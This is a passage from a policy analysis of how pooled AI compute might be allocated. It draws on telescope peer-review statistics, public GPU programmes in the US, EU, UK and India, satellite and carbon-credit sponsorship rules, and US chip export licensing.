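Referees disagree a great deal about which telescope proposals are best. Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, analysed about 15,000 proposals and more than 140,000 grades from eight years at the European Southern Observatory (ESO). When one referee put a proposal in the top quarter, another referee on the same panel did so only about a third of the time, compared with a quarter if grading were random. Using a statistical model, Patat estimated that two separate panels of six would share about 55% of their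 top quarter before any discussion.

If 100 proposals competed for 25 places, two such panels would choose about 14 of the same winners, compared with about six for two random draws. The panels also agreed on about 55% of the worst quarter, but on only 33% of each middle quarter. Experts are therefore fairly useful for finding the strongest and weakest proposals, but much less useful for ranking the ones in between.

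Patat's two panels were hypothetical, although resampling real referees in groups of three supported his model. In 2014, NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, had two committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Patat found his model fully consistent with these results. A larger repeat in 2021 gave similar results.

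The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a radio observatory in Chile, has an even longer record. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) covers over 20,000 proposals from 2011 to 2025. One of its tests is whether two reviewers who have both read the same two proposals prefer the same one.

| Comparison | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| ESO: two referees, top quarter | About 33% | 25% |
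| ESO: two panels of six, top quarter (model) | 55% | 25% |
| ALMA: two panel members, order of a pair, before discussion | 56–57% | 50% |
| ALMA: two panel members, order of a pair, after discussion | 63–71% | 50% |

Discussion makes panel members agree more, but it doesn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate, because one persuasive member may have changed everybody's mind. Carpenter and Corvillón cite studies in which separate panels reached substantially different results even though the members of each panel agreed with one another.

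More reviewers would reduce chance, though slowly. ALMA now asks ten people to rank each proposal within a set of ten, and their ranks typically vary by about 2.6 places. If they judge independently, the average rank is uncertain by about 0.8 of a place (2.6 / √10). Halving that would take 40 reviewers per proposal. A compute pool could find 40 reviewers for each of a few very large requests, but probably not for each of hundreds of university projects.

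### When applicants review one another

By 2019, ALMA's panels needed 158 reviewers, each of whom assessed about 100 proposals. To spread the work, ALMA adopted *distributed peer review*, in which every team that applies must supply a reviewer. Each reviewer ranks ten proposals without meeting the other reviewers, and a team whose reviewer fails to do the work loses its chance of telescope time. An earlier pilot had covered 249 proposals, according to *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (2022).

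The new system produced much the same pattern of rankings as the old one. Reviewers agreed about as often as panel members had before discussion, and the best-ranked proposals covered an equally wide range of science. Other reviewers rated students' reviews about as highly as those of senior scientists. But 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers. Reviewers also rated 10% of written reviews as poor, so an applicant who receives ten reviews has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one poor one.

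Matching reviewers to subjects they know has gone reasonably well. In ALMA's first large round of distributed peer review, about 90% of assignments fitted the reviewer's expertise, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022). ESO introduced distributed peer review for requests under 16 hours in late 2022, with 379 reviewers for 435 proposals. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (2026) uses that round to test ways of finding expert reviewers, and reports that traditional statistical methods did better than generative AI.

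In distributed review, where applicants rank each other's proposals, an applicant could try to win by ranking rivals last. At ALMA this would achieve little, because each reviewer sees ten of roughly 1,600 proposals and contributes a tenth of each one's score. But if six AI companies competed for most of a pool, each could push down all of its main rivals. Distributed review therefore suits the many small academic requests much better than the few enormous ones.

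Distributed review also changes which countries reviewers come from. ALMA used to choose panel members roughly in proportion to each region's share of observing time. Under the new system, Europeans have made up 37–41% of reviewers, above their old target of 33.75%, and Chileans 3–6%, below their target of 10%. In a compute pool, countries with many applicants would also supply most of the reviewers.

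### Hiding applicants' names

Reviewers for the Hubble Space Telescope stopped seeing applicants' names in 2018. In that round, 8.7% of proposals led by women succeeded, compared with 8.0% of those led by men. Men had done better for many years before that. There were only about 40 awards, so one more or one fewer would have changed the comparison. More first-time applicants also won telescope time in the following years.

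At ALMA, too, seeing applicants' names seems to have influenced reviewers, mainly in favor of experienced applicants. Carpenter and Corvillón found no significant difference between men's and women's rankings under either review system. The most experienced applicants, who had applied in every round, had a clear advantage under the old panels and a much smaller one later. Their rankings began to fall in 2019, when ALMA shuffled the order of names on proposals but still used panels, so anonymity is a more likely cause than distributed review. First-time applicants still received the worst rankings, and some may have needed more practice.

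INCITE takes the opposite approach. Its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* requires biographical sketches, because reviewers must judge whether the team can do the work. The programme instead helps newcomers by reserving 10% of its computing time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate. In 2026 they received 16%, although only 13 of 37 applicants succeeded.

For pooled compute, anonymity makes sense when reviewers compare the scientific value of projects, but much less sense when deciding whether to allow a training run, since an applicant's security and past conduct affect how dangerous the run is. An approval body could rank projects without names and then have different officials check who the applicants are. A few AI companies might still be easy to recognise from the size of their requests.

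### National shares and a single ranking

Countries that pay for a facility usually expect a share of its time, even if their scientists do not write the highest-ranked proposals. At the ALMA telescope, Europe and North America each get 33.75% of the time, East Asia gets 22.5% and Chile gets 10%. Reviewers rank all proposals in a single list, but proposals compete mainly for their own region's share.

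Suppose a machine has ten equal slots, six reserved for region A and four for region B. A's proposals take eight of the top ten places in the ranking, and B's best four rank sixth, ninth, twelfth and fifteenth. On merit alone, A would get eight slots. With the reserved shares, B's twelfth- and fifteenth-ranked proposals get slots instead of A's eighth and tenth.

This probably does little harm to the science, although it looks unfair to the two losing teams. The evidence from ESO and ALMA suggests that another panel could easily have reversed the order of the eighth and twelfth proposals. Regional shares do more harm when a region has so few good applicants that filling its slots means going far down the list. When ALMA's panels dropped weak proposals before their meetings, the observatory set a different cut-off for each region, so that every region still had requests for at least twice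 its available time.

The shares also protect regions that reviewers tend to rank lower. Proposals from North America and Europe have done better than average under both of ALMA's review systems, and those from Chile and East Asia have done worse, though East Asian rankings have improved since 2022. The data can't separate bias from differences in experience, funding or quality. With fixed shares, the partners can keep using the telescope without having to agree on the cause.

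Larger projects make every share harder to divide. The median request for ALMA's main array nearly tripled between 2016 and 2025, while the available time grew from about 3,000 to 4,300 hours. Accepted proposals fell from about 420 to 250 a round. If AI training runs keep growing, a small country's share of a pool might cover at most one large project.

### Lotteries near the cut-off

If experts can't rank the proposals in the middle, they could use a partial lottery, accepting the best proposals, rejecting the worst and drawing lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used random selection for some exploratory grants since 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when it can't separate proposals near its funding line.

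INCITE could have accepted, say, 40 outstanding proposals in 2026 and chosen the other 35 by lottery from about 85 that its panels also considered meritorious. Each proposal in the lottery would have had a 41% chance. Reviewers would have saved time, and powerful applicants would have gained nothing by lobbying for those 35 places. The lottery wouldn't necessarily have led to better science, and a panel could still have favoured its friends when deciding which proposals to accept outright and which to enter in the draw.

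Lotteries are much better for allocating compute than for deciding which workloads to permit. Drawing lots between two safe projects is reasonable, but if reviewers can't tell whether a training run is safe, they need more information or a smaller run.

### AI-written proposals and AI reviewers

Human experts rated AI-written research plans about as highly as human-written ones in a blind test reported in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eight research ideas to human researchers and to three AI models from mid-2025, then collected 32 one-page plans. Four human and two AI reviewers scored the plans without being told who wrote them. The human reviewers still correctly guessed which plans were AI-written every time. The two AI reviewers gave AI-written plans about one point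 more on a five-point scale.

A one-point advantage would decide many awards, so a pool that relied on AI reviewers would push applicants to let AI write their proposals. Eight ideas are a small sample, and one page is far shorter than a supercomputer application. But newer models write better, and their proposals may be harder to recognise.

Early AI reviewers were nearly useless for ranking proposals. In *What is the Role of Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT-4 rated ESO proposals excellent even when human reviewers had found them mediocre, and it put them in random order when asked to rank them. A later system, *AstroReview* (2025), identifies with 87% accuracy which proposals won telescope time. Matching past committees' choices means less, however, if another committee would have chosen differently. The system can also help improve proposals, so an applicant with access to a pool's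 AI reviewer could keep revising until the score was high enough.

### Judging danger

Telescope reviewers compare projects that are almost all harmless. When they make a mistake, a good team usually loses a year before it can apply again. Reviewers of AI training runs would also have to recognise the rare project that could do serious harm, and none of these studies measures how well experts do that.

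INCITE has to consider misuse, and it does so with fixed prohibitions. Users may not put classified information, or information about developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, on its machines. These rules are easier to apply than a judgement about what a new model might be able to do, but they wouldn't catch a protein model that could help somebody design a toxin if its training data looked harmless.

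Averaging scores works well for judging merit but could be a mistake for safety. If nine reviewers admire a project and the tenth notices a serious danger, the average will still be high. ESO normally drops low-scoring proposals before the panel meets, but brings one back if the referees' grades differ widely or a panel member asks. A compute pool could similarly require a discussion whenever one reviewer raised an alarm, though this would produce many false alarms. If each of ten reviewers independently objected to 5% of harmless projects, about 40% of harmless projects would need a discussion.

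Adding reviewers reduces random error, but deception is harder to deal with. If a company or an army hides the purpose of a training run, all ten reviewers may believe the same false account and agree perfectly. Astronomers exaggerate too, but they have little reason to disguise what they want to observe. Reviewers would need access to the code, the data and the running job to catch an applicant determined to deceive them. The approval body could also test reviewers with invented applications that contain a hidden danger, and record how many they miss.

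## Public AI compute programmes and the governments that select applicants

Governments already allocate scarce AI chips to applicants. The programmes in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and India are much smaller than the proposed pools, but they have working rules, queues and successful applicants. They mostly measure requests in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one GPU, the type of chip that includes Nvidia's H100, running for an hour. The university that wanted 500 chips for three months would be asking for about 1.08 million GPU hours.

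### The four programmes

The National AI Research Resource in the United States began in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. It provides time on federal supercomputers and cloud credits from companies, so its capacity is hard to express as a number of chips. In September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center won a five-year, $35 million agreement to run it as a permanent programme, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026). It aims to help researchers who lack the machines that large technology companies have, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub*.

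Under the pilot's rules, which Granted reproduces, researchers at American universities, non-profits and public bodies could apply, as could small companies with federal grants. Each machine could also have its own eligibility rules, so a good project might still be barred from the most suitable chips. Small requests take two weeks. For a year-long project, researchers write a three-page application, and if they apply by the 15th, they get a decision by the end of the following month. Granted counts more than 600 supported projects.

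The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating countries. Wood (2025), in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, counts 30,324 GPUs in operation, another 27,104 on the way, and 2,334 projects since 2021. Some of the machines belong to "AI factories", whose staff also help companies and scientists train models.

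European start-ups can get small amounts of compute within days. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) offers access within two working days, after a check of eligibility and technical fit. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU hours within four working days, which the university's 500 chips would use up in about four days. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* includes a third option for companies that need more. Scientists wait longer. EuroHPC JU (2026) allows one month for peer review of AI projects and six months for the largest requests.

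Reviewers score scientific AI projects from 0 to 5 on each of three criteria. Under the rules in EuroHPC JU (2024), a proposal needs at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total, and those that pass get compute in order of arrival until it runs out. A proposal with 10 points can therefore get compute ahead of a later one with 15. This is easier to defend than it looks, because reviewers of telescope proposals are bad at ranking those of middling quality, though it favours teams that can write an application quickly.

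The UK's AI Research Resource has far more demand than it can meet. Its main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, and the UK government's *AI Research Resource* also lists a machine in Cambridge called Zenith. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Running continuously, they would supply about 48 million GPU hours a year. Start-ups alone requested more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, according to *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) by Sovereign AI, a government programme that invests in AI companies. Sovereign AI doubled the compute for start-ups in response.

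The 2026 call for larger projects offered 8 million GPU hours, enough for only five awards at the 1.4 million maximum. According to the UK government's *AI open access call*, each applicant reviews up to five other proposals. The organisers put reviewers and proposals in separate pools so that nobody can improve their ranking by marking down a rival. Proposals then go into three tiers, with a partial lottery if there isn't enough compute for a whole tier. Officials make the final decision and may later pause a project to free the machine for urgent national needs.

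Start-ups can instead apply to Sovereign AI for up to a million GPU hours each. The criteria in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* include technical quality and strategic relevance to the UK. Tarre (2026) reports in *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* that Cosine, a London company that makes AI coding models, received 500,000 GPU hours, and that the government's venture arm got an option to invest in the company's next funding round. The government may therefore end up owning part of a company it selected for compute.

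The IndiaAI Mission charges ₹65 (roughly 70 US cents) an hour for compute, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office. By March 2026 the mission had 38,231 GPUs and had approved 190 projects, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). IndiaAI automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU hours. A committee decides on larger requests every month, and applicants wait about two to six weeks.

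Most of India's early GPU allocations and subsidies went to Sarvam AI, which the government had chosen to build a national model. The company held 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs allocated at the time and received 88% of the subsidies, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*. Veda.ng, a personal website that draws on press reports, says the subsidy took the form of securities that convert into shares. Total subsidies have since grown about twelvefold, to ₹13.3 billion, according to IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, so Sarvam's early award is now a much smaller part of the total.

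India's government has chosen 12 model developers from more than 500 proposals. An unnamed source told Outlook Business that foundation model developers would get free compute and other users would get 40% off (*Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*). Veda.ng cites the small number of beneficiaries, only a few hundred, as its reason for suspecting that eligibility rules have left many chips idle. The number of beneficiaries is weak evidence of this, since a single award can occupy thousands of chips.

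A university in each place would face these conditions for its 1.08 million GPU hours:

| Programme | Main grounds for selection | Wait for a decision | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Merit, and the rules of each machine | 6 to 11 weeks | Free |
| EuroHPC | Minimum scores, then order of arrival for AI projects | One to six months | Free |
| United Kingdom | Merit in priority fields, then a partial lottery | At least five weeks after the deadline | Free |
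| India | Eligibility, technical plan and expected impact | Two to six weeks | About ₹70 million |

UK companies get free compute too, but it can make up at most 35% to 70% of their project's cost, depending on the company's size and the type of work. They have to pay for the rest.

### Checks on people, projects and models

Scientific merit counts for much less in some of these programmes than in telescope reviews. The UK lists priority fields, including medical research and fusion energy, and gives preference to work in areas where the country is already strong. The protein model would fit these criteria well, but a historian's model for reading old manuscripts probably would not, even if the proposal were very good.

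Support for start-ups can also take priority over a panel's judgement. EuroHPC sets aside up to 30% of its computing time for industrial innovation, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). Companies that have won certain EU innovation awards skip the evaluation and get priority access. This avoids a second review, but it means that whoever picks the award winners also decides who can use a supercomputer.

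The security checks cover people and institutions. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, expects applicants to its *AIRR compute opportunity* to do due diligence on their British and foreign collaborators. Sovereign AI investigates the companies it supports. Small British firms can get up to 20,000 GPU hours after an official considers whether the project is in scope, whether the compute would help, and whether anyone has raised a compliance concern. UKRI allows up to two months for this.

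None of these criteria requires anyone to judge how dangerous the finished model could be. The UK asks about ethics and responsible research, which might prompt a reviewer to worry about toxins, but reviewers may have no expertise in them and don't test the model. Sovereign AI even lists "dual-use systems", technology with both civilian and military uses, among its priorities.

Yet some awards are large by the standards of MIRI's draft treaties. At half the rated speed of an H100, the UK's maximum award would allow a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the size at which MIRI's proposed ban would begin. Veda.ng reports that Sarvam was awarded 4,096 chips for six months. If Sarvam used them all for a single training run, it would reach about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

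The lack of a safety test makes some sense while applicants can rent similar chips elsewhere. An approval body can learn a lot from these programmes about how to allocate compute but, without such a test, very little about how to decide whether a workload should be permitted.

### How EuroHPC shares its machines

EuroHPC is the nearest working example of internationally pooled compute. Its 2021 founding regulation (available on EUR-Lex) gives the European Commission and each participating state one representative on a Governing Board. The Commission votes for the EU as a whole and holds half of all votes, which it can't split. The states share the other half in proportions that depend on the decision.

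| Decision | How states share their half | Majority required |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules for supercomputers | Equally | The Commission and at least half of the states |
| Choice of host for a new supercomputer | EU members only | The Commission and 55% of EU members, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a supercomputer, and its later sale | In proportion to contributions | 75% of all votes |
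| Access rules for AI gigafactories | EU members only | The Commission and 55% of EU members, with 65% of their population |

A country that pays more therefore has more say over buying a machine, but not over the rules for using it, where Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. If all 33 countries in the original regulation took part, passing a rule would require the agreement of the Commission and at least 17 countries. The Commission would have about 18% of the power on the Banzhaf index, and each country about 2.5%. The index badly understates the Commission's power, as it does the power of the American veto at the IMF.

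The Board also approves the lists of projects selected for larger awards, most recently in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. This gives governments a final review of individual applicants after scientists have chosen them. It is unclear whether governments have ever removed an applicant.

Contributions matter much more for computing time. The EU's share of time on a machine matches its share of the total cost, up to 50% for a large machine and 35% for a mid-sized one. The rest goes to the host country or to a group of countries that divide it among themselves.

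If the EU pays €250 million of the €500 million it costs to buy and run a machine, half of the machine's time is joint, and researchers from every eligible country can compete for it. Researchers in the host country can try for the joint half and, if that fails, apply to their own government for the other half. Researchers from a country that hosts no machine can apply only for joint time. The Board must monitor how much joint time goes to each country and may offer training where people lack the skills to compete, but the regulation sets no national quotas like those at the ALMA telescope.

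EuroHPC normally selects projects by peer review, but its Board can write separate rules for projects it considers strategic. Its director must also give direct access to projects that the EU considers essential in an emergency, or for its security and defence. The version of the EuroHPC regulation that EU governments adopted in January 2026 omits the 2021 wording that use should focus on civilian applications.

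To apply for joint time, a user must live or be based in an EU country or an associated one. EuroHPC JU's list of eligible countries for its older machines includes Armenia, Israel, Tunisia and the United Kingdom. The Board can admit someone based elsewhere, such as in Brazil or India, but only in a justified case that takes the EU's interests into account. Eligibility depends on location rather than nationality, so a Belarusian exile at a Polish university can apply without a letter from the Belarusian or Polish government.

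The EU plans "AI gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, and EuroHPC opened the competition to build them in July 2026. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), participating countries will jointly buy computing time in them. Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), the EU will pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. One or more states must pay at least as much, and the EU and each contributing state will get time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU pays 17% and the states together pay the same, public bodies will control about a third of the time, and the mostly private consortium that runs the site will control the rest.

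The consortium can sell its computing time, but a committee of the Commission and the paying states must approve any access agreement with a foreign organisation that might threaten the EU's interests. This is quite close to an international body approving users of a large AI cluster. But the requirement depends on where the user comes from, so a European company with a dangerous training plan would not need this approval. Norway and other participants outside the EU can vote on the EU's access rules for supercomputers, but not for gigafactories.

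### When an applicant needs a government's consent

EuroHPC users can apply directly because the members have already agreed on who is eligible. Many international systems deal only with governments, so an applicant must first persuade its own government. Under MIRI's treaty drafts, applications for training runs would also go through governments. Two older systems, for satellites and carbon credits, show what happens when an applicant's government is unhelpful.

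A satellite operator needs radio frequencies that other satellites won't interfere with. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, keeps the international register of frequencies and orbits, but accepts filings only from governments. The operator gives its plans to a national regulator, which sends them to the ITU and then negotiates with any country whose satellites might suffer interference. In most frequency bands, earlier filings have priority, so an operator with a slow regulator can lose priority to a competitor.

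Operators in Taiwan face a worse problem than delay because Taiwan has no seat at the ITU, where Beijing represents China. Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom got around this by sharing a satellite with Singapore Telecom. The satellite was launched in 1998 to an orbital position that Singapore had filed for. Chunghwa was a large company with a willing partner, and a small company might have had to give up.

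Other satellite operators have looked for a more helpful government. In 2021 Rwanda, which had almost no satellites of its own, filed for a network of 327,320 satellites on behalf of a venture led by the American entrepreneur Greg Wyler. Tonga had made a business of such filings by the late 1980s, when it filed for 16 orbital positions, far more than it could use. It ended up with about six after other operators objected. The company with the right to market them belonged mostly to the king's daughter, so anyone who wanted Tonga's sponsorship had to deal with the royal family.

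National authorities sometimes have good reasons to refuse an application. In December 2017, US regulators turned down Swarm Technologies, a start-up whose satellites might have been too small for others to track and avoid. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket a few weeks later anyway, and later agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty.

The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, let companies earn carbon credits by cutting emissions in developing countries. Each project needed a letter of approval from the host government, confirming that the country was taking part voluntarily and that the project would help its sustainable development. An international board then checked the technical case, but it could not register any project without the letter.

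Host governments used the letter for other purposes. From 2005, China approved only companies under Chinese ownership or control, and it took 65% of the revenue from projects that destroyed certain industrial gases. Its officials reportedly also refused letters to companies that sold their credits below an unofficial minimum price. Some countries were slow to create an office that could sign the letters. This may be one reason Africa had only a few per cent of the projects, though it also had less industry and finance.

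A government's consent could also hide its own people's objections. The Ngäbe, an indigenous people in Panama, protested for years that the government had approved the Barro Blanco dam without properly consulting them. The project stayed on the international register until Panama withdrew its approval in 2016. In 2011, the board registered a biogas project in Honduras despite allegations of serious human rights abuses in a land conflict there, because it had no mandate to investigate them.

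Nobody knows how many good projects these two systems lost, because the ITU and the climate board have records only of the applications that reached them. Neither register includes operators that gave up after being refused in their own countries.

### Should a compute pool require a sponsor?

The best argument for sponsorship is that somebody has to answer for an accident. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for what their private companies do in space and must supervise them. An international AI body would have no police and could not easily recover damages from a small company. A sponsoring government could fine the company, search its offices or arrest its managers.

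Governments also know things about applicants that a secretariat in another country wouldn't, such as who really owns a company or whether a researcher works for the army. This knowledge helps only if the government is willing to share it, and a government may hide its own army's involvement in an application.

Sponsorship also keeps a training run within local law, such as privacy or copyright law. A pool could achieve much of this without giving governments a veto, because the country hosting the chips can enforce its laws whether or not it sponsored the user.

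People whose work a government dislikes are the most likely to miss out on compute. A dissident group might want to train a model that helps people evade censorship, or a minority might want one in a language its government discourages. Exiles may have no government willing to vouch for them.

Rival firms could have trouble getting access even in a democracy. If the UK used its option to buy shares in Cosine, and a pool then required British applicants to have the UK government's sponsorship, Cosine's competitors would need approval from a part-owner of Cosine. They might get it, but they would have good reason to doubt that the decision was fair.

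The simplest remedy is to let applicants apply directly to the pool. The pool could ask the applicant's government for information, give it perhaps 30 days to object on listed grounds such as fraud or a weapons link, and then decide for itself. A government could no longer block an application by doing nothing. EuroHPC shows that direct application can work, but most of its members share the EU's courts and many of its laws. Countries with less in common would probably insist on more control.

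A pool could also reserve some compute for applicants whose governments had refused or ignored them. Reserving 5% of an allocation the size of the UK's open call would provide 400,000 GPU hours, enough for eight projects of 50,000 hours each but not for the university's protein model. An independent panel would have to choose the recipients, and it should keep applications confidential where a government might punish applicants for bypassing it.

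Sponsorship by another member would suit larger projects, because someone would still be responsible for them. Taiwan's arrangement with Singapore is a precedent. However, some countries might sell sponsorship without supervising the projects. To discourage this, a pool could require applicants to have a real connection to the sponsoring country, such as a laboratory there, and make the sponsor liable for harm. It could also reduce the allocation of a country whose sponsored projects repeatedly broke the rules.

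The case for requiring a sponsor grows stronger as the safety concern increases. A pool might reasonably insist that some member, not necessarily the applicant's own government, take responsibility for a training run that could hurt people in other countries. Reviewers have little need for a government's consent when they are dividing compute among harmless projects. None of the remedies does much for applicants who still live under the hostile government, which can block their connection to the data centre or arrest them.

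## How technical review turns political: export licensing and widening mandates

Governments already decide who may buy AI chips in large numbers, mainly through *export licences*, which give permission to send controlled goods, technology or services abroad. AI chips are "dual-use" goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and licensing such goods is the closest existing practice to approving AI workloads. Officials look at a named buyer, a quantity of computing power and an intended use, and can attach conditions that last long after the sale. The main difference from approving workloads on internationally pooled compute is that one government decides and is free to put its own interests first.

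### From control list to licence

American export licensing begins with a control list, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, classifies goods by their technical specifications and sets out which destinations require a licence. Other rules cover particular buyers and uses, so the same chip may need a licence for one customer but not another.

The exporter then submits an application that names the product, the buyer and the purpose. For some sales BIS applies a presumption of denial, so the exporter has to show why its case is exceptional. BIS reviews other applications case by case, without that presumption.

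The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review the application and have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the Commerce official who chairs a joint committee decides. Although engineers begin the review, a department that objects to the decision can take the case to a more senior committee, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the president. If BIS intends to refuse the application, it tells the applicant, who normally has 20 days to respond.

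Many approvals come with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's H200 (released in 2023) and similar products to China. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delays and that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States.

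A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 brings export licensing closer to workload approval. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 trillion operations per second × 16 bits), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

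The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. A data centre in Europe might therefore need American permission to use 1,000 H100s for a Chinese company. But the rule depends on who the customer is, so the same threshold would apply to a Chinese hospital chain and a Chinese weapons maker.

### CoCom and the allies' suspicions

Western governments ran a joint licensing system for most of the Cold War through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members. It had no treaty and kept its proceedings confidential. Its members agreed on lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods to keep from the Soviet Union and its allies. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could block.

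Under a unanimity rule with 17 members, only one of the 131,072 possible coalitions can approve a sale, the one that includes every member. The committee still approved many exceptions, because members bargained and each expected to need the others' consent later. The United States objected most often. By the 1970s it was also asking for more exceptions than any other member, which made its allies wonder whether its objections were entirely about security.

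Computers were a frequent cause of these disputes. Around 1970 the British company ICL wanted to sell two large machines to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. Washington objected because the machines might help nuclear weapons research. It gave way in 1971, on conditions that included checks on how the institute used them. The security concern was reasonable, but American firms were ICL's main competitors, and ICL could lose the order during a long review even if Washington eventually approved the sale.

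The suspicion was mutual. Americans often thought that Europeans and Japanese cared more about sales than security, and in 1987 they learned that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines suitable for making quieter submarine propellers. The company had falsely described the machines to get a Japanese licence. Europeans pointed to 1982, when the US government tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline while American farmers were selling grain to the Soviet Union. The United States imposed the pipeline ban unilaterally, but the ban made other CoCom members less willing to believe American explanations.

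Governments could also ignore CoCom. The committee kept stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain announced that it would apply the same controls to both, and other members followed. CoCom closed in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, each government makes its own licensing decisions, and no other member can veto them.

These cases show that a veto held by competitors creates suspicion even when the objection is sound. We can't tell from them how often members used the veto for commercial reasons, because an official who wanted to help a domestic firm was unlikely to say so. The November draft by Scher and colleagues would give a similar veto to the United States and China, which trust each other much less than the members of CoCom did.

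### Nvidia's sales to China

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had slowed down to meet earlier limits. By August, officials were willing to license it and expected 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. Nvidia warned investors that such a request could lead to litigation and help competitors that didn't have to pay.

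The payment had no clear security purpose, because a chip is no less useful to an army when its maker gives up 15% of the price. It also raised legal questions, since American law forbids the government to charge a fee for considering an export licence and the Constitution bans taxes on exports.

The H200 arrangement had a firmer legal basis. President Trump approved sales to China in December 2025 after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 25% of the sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). In January 2026 the president imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips not intended for use in the United States (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). H200s are made in Taiwan, so Nvidia owes the tariff when it imports China-bound chips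 for testing at an American laboratory.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) justifies the tariff by calling American dependence on foreign chipmakers a threat to national security. The justification for the laboratory test is that it confirms the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. Both reasons are plausible, but together the two measures collect the share of revenue that the president had already announced.

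| Condition | Stated security reason | Economic or diplomatic benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of H20 revenue | None in any regulation | Money for the government |
| Tests of H200s in the United States | Confirm the chips' performance | Makes the chips subject to the 25% tariff |
| American customers come first | Keep US computing capacity ahead | Protects American buyers from shortages |
| Checks on remote users | Keep out prohibited users | Little |
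| Investment in US data centres (draft rule) | None by itself, though security guarantees were an alternative | Foreign money for American projects |

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional committee report described in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the companies had requested. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

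Few of these chips reached China. The first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue for one quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Others piled up in Hong Kong because Beijing held back its own approvals, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. Either government could in effect stop a sale the other had allowed, much as either set of inspectors could under the November draft.

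How BIS reached its decisions is less certain. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections. This may have been lawful, because the rules allow Commerce to prevail when departments disagree. But if the accounts are right, review by several departments was a much weaker check than the written rules suggest.

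Political pressure also affected proposals to tighten controls. Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump approved action against suspected chip smuggling three times in 2026, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick repeatedly delayed it. At one meeting, Lutnick reportedly warned of a trade war with China. The account relies on unnamed officials, some of whom disagreed with Lutnick, and the Commerce Department denied that one of the reported confrontations took place.

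### Investment and diplomacy as conditions

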